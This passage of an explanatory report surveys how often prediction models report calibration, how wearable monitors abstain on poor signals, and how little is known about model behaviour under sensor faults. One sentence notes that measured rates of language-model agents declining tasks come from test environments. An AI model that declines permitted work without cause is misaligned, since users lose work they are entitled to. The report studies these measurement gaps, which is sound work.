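The best counts of how often calibration is reported come from reviews of medical prediction models, and they vary widely. In *Identification of undiagnosed valvular heart disease in the community*, which covers tools that search routine health records for heart-valve disease, developers had assessed calibration for 11 of 33 models, or 33%. *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* found calibration measures for 22 of 35 sets of results, or 63%. *Predictive models for post-ERCP pancreatitis*, which covers a complication of an endoscopic procedure, lists a calibration plot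 or a standard test of fit for at least 14 of 21 studies, or 67%. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, which covers tears in the wall of the aorta, gives a share of 72.5% of studies. These percentages shouldn't be averaged, because some reviews count models, while others count sets of results or studies.

By contrast, all 21 pancreatitis studies reported how well their models ranked patients by risk, but that can't replace a calibration check. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared several methods on patients with suspected blood clots and found that methods that ranked patients about equally well could still differ substantially in calibration.

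Studies counted as reporting calibration can still give little detail about it. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* examined seven models for an infection that affects dialysis patients. Three studies reported some form of calibration, but two gave only a plot without numbers and the third only a goodness-of-fit test. None gave the calibration slope, so a reader couldn't tell how overconfident the forecasts were. *Artificial-Intelligence-Based Radiologic, Histopathologic, and Molecular Models*, a review of models for salivary gland tumors, found only one study that reported explicit calibration results.

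A Brier score is also of little use without the base rate. The median score in the opioid review was 0.078, which would mean no skill if 8.5% of patients had the outcome and a skill score of about 0.5 if 20% did.

Remote sensing papers seem to report calibration less often than medical ones, since none of the 152 that Lehmann and colleagues checked did so. If those papers were a random sample, the true share would very likely be below about 2%.

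These counts cover only published models, many of which may never be used in a clinic or a control room. They also come from only two fields, so they are a poor guide to what grid operators or factories do.

#### Checking it under faults

The medical reviews record whether researchers assessed calibration, but not whether they did so with faulty instruments. The closest check they record is external validation, which tests a model on data from somewhere else. Of 33 models for heart-valve disease, 21 (64%) had been externally validated. A new hospital may use different instruments, but it also has different patients, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of measurement. It is also unlikely to show what happens when a sensor sticks for a few hours.

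In the opioid review, 63% of models had a calibration result. If that share holds more generally, at most 63% of models have a calibration result for faulty inputs. The share seems much more likely to be near zero, since even the main fault benchmarks score only point forecasts.

#### Widening or abstaining automatically

Wearable health monitors often include a step like the navigation check. *From Biosignals to Bedside* (Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba, 2026) reviews systems that estimate heart rate, detect irregular heartbeats or track sleep. Movement, sweat and poor skin contact can all corrupt the signal, so many systems first classify each stretch of it as usable or unusable for a particular purpose. The result determines whether the device uses its estimate, defers, or requests another measurement.

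A quality check can reject real data, as the filter did with genuine storm readings in 1999. Oloko-Oba and colleagues warn that simple detectors can mistake atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, for a corrupted signal. A monitor that rejected such stretches would give no estimate when the patient needed one. They suggest considering risk and signal quality together, so that a high risk estimate from a poor signal leads to a new measurement instead of an immediate alarm or no response.

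Abstention can also make a heart monitor look better than it is. In one validation study, researchers compared a wrist monitor with an electrocardiogram patch that patients wore for 14 days. The wrist monitor could not analyze a sizeable share of the 15-minute intervals, and its measured performance changed sharply when the researchers assumed the worst about those intervals. A monitor that analyzes 80% of the intervals with atrial fibrillation and detects 95% of those would have a sensitivity of 95% among analyzed intervals, but only 76% overall if nobody follows up on the rest.

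The review recommends that developers state what their system does when a channel is missing or low quality. It also cites earlier work that found many studies of real-time wearables don't clearly describe how the systems operate. Without that information, nobody can count how many systems defer and how many keep giving estimates as if the signal were good.

#### Acting on it

Evidence about users is even scarcer. The search for the heart-valve review found no studies of the clinical impact of the 33 models it covered. Only one model had a decision curve analysis, which estimates whether acting on a model's forecasts would do more good than harm at various risk thresholds. In the opioid review, 11 of 35 sets of results had one. Such an analysis assumes that doctors follow the forecast, so it can't show whether they do, or whether they become more cautious when an interval widens.

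Aviation has the clearest rules, but the FAA's figures cover signals and availability, not what pilots did. The measured rates at which language-model agents report faults and decline tasks come from test environments, not deployed use.

#### The missing count

Neither the medical reviews nor the FAA report includes a count of how often deployed forecasting models widen, fall back to the base rate or stay sharp after a sensor fault. The WAAS alert rate comes closest, but it describes an unusually safety-critical system with redundant satellites, surveyed reference stations and a legal duty to warn. It shows that routine widening is feasible under those conditions, but it isn't evidence that ordinary factory or traffic models do the same.

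An operator with many similar sensors could estimate the missing rates from maintenance records. For each confirmed fault, it would compare forecasts issued during the fault with those from healthy periods and record whether the interval widened, the system switched to a fallback, or nothing changed. Recording what users did next would also help. About 100 independent faults would be enough to estimate the share of each response to within ten percentage points. The sample must include faults that caused no harm and faults discovered only later, because a list of alarms would omit every case in which the system stayed sharp.
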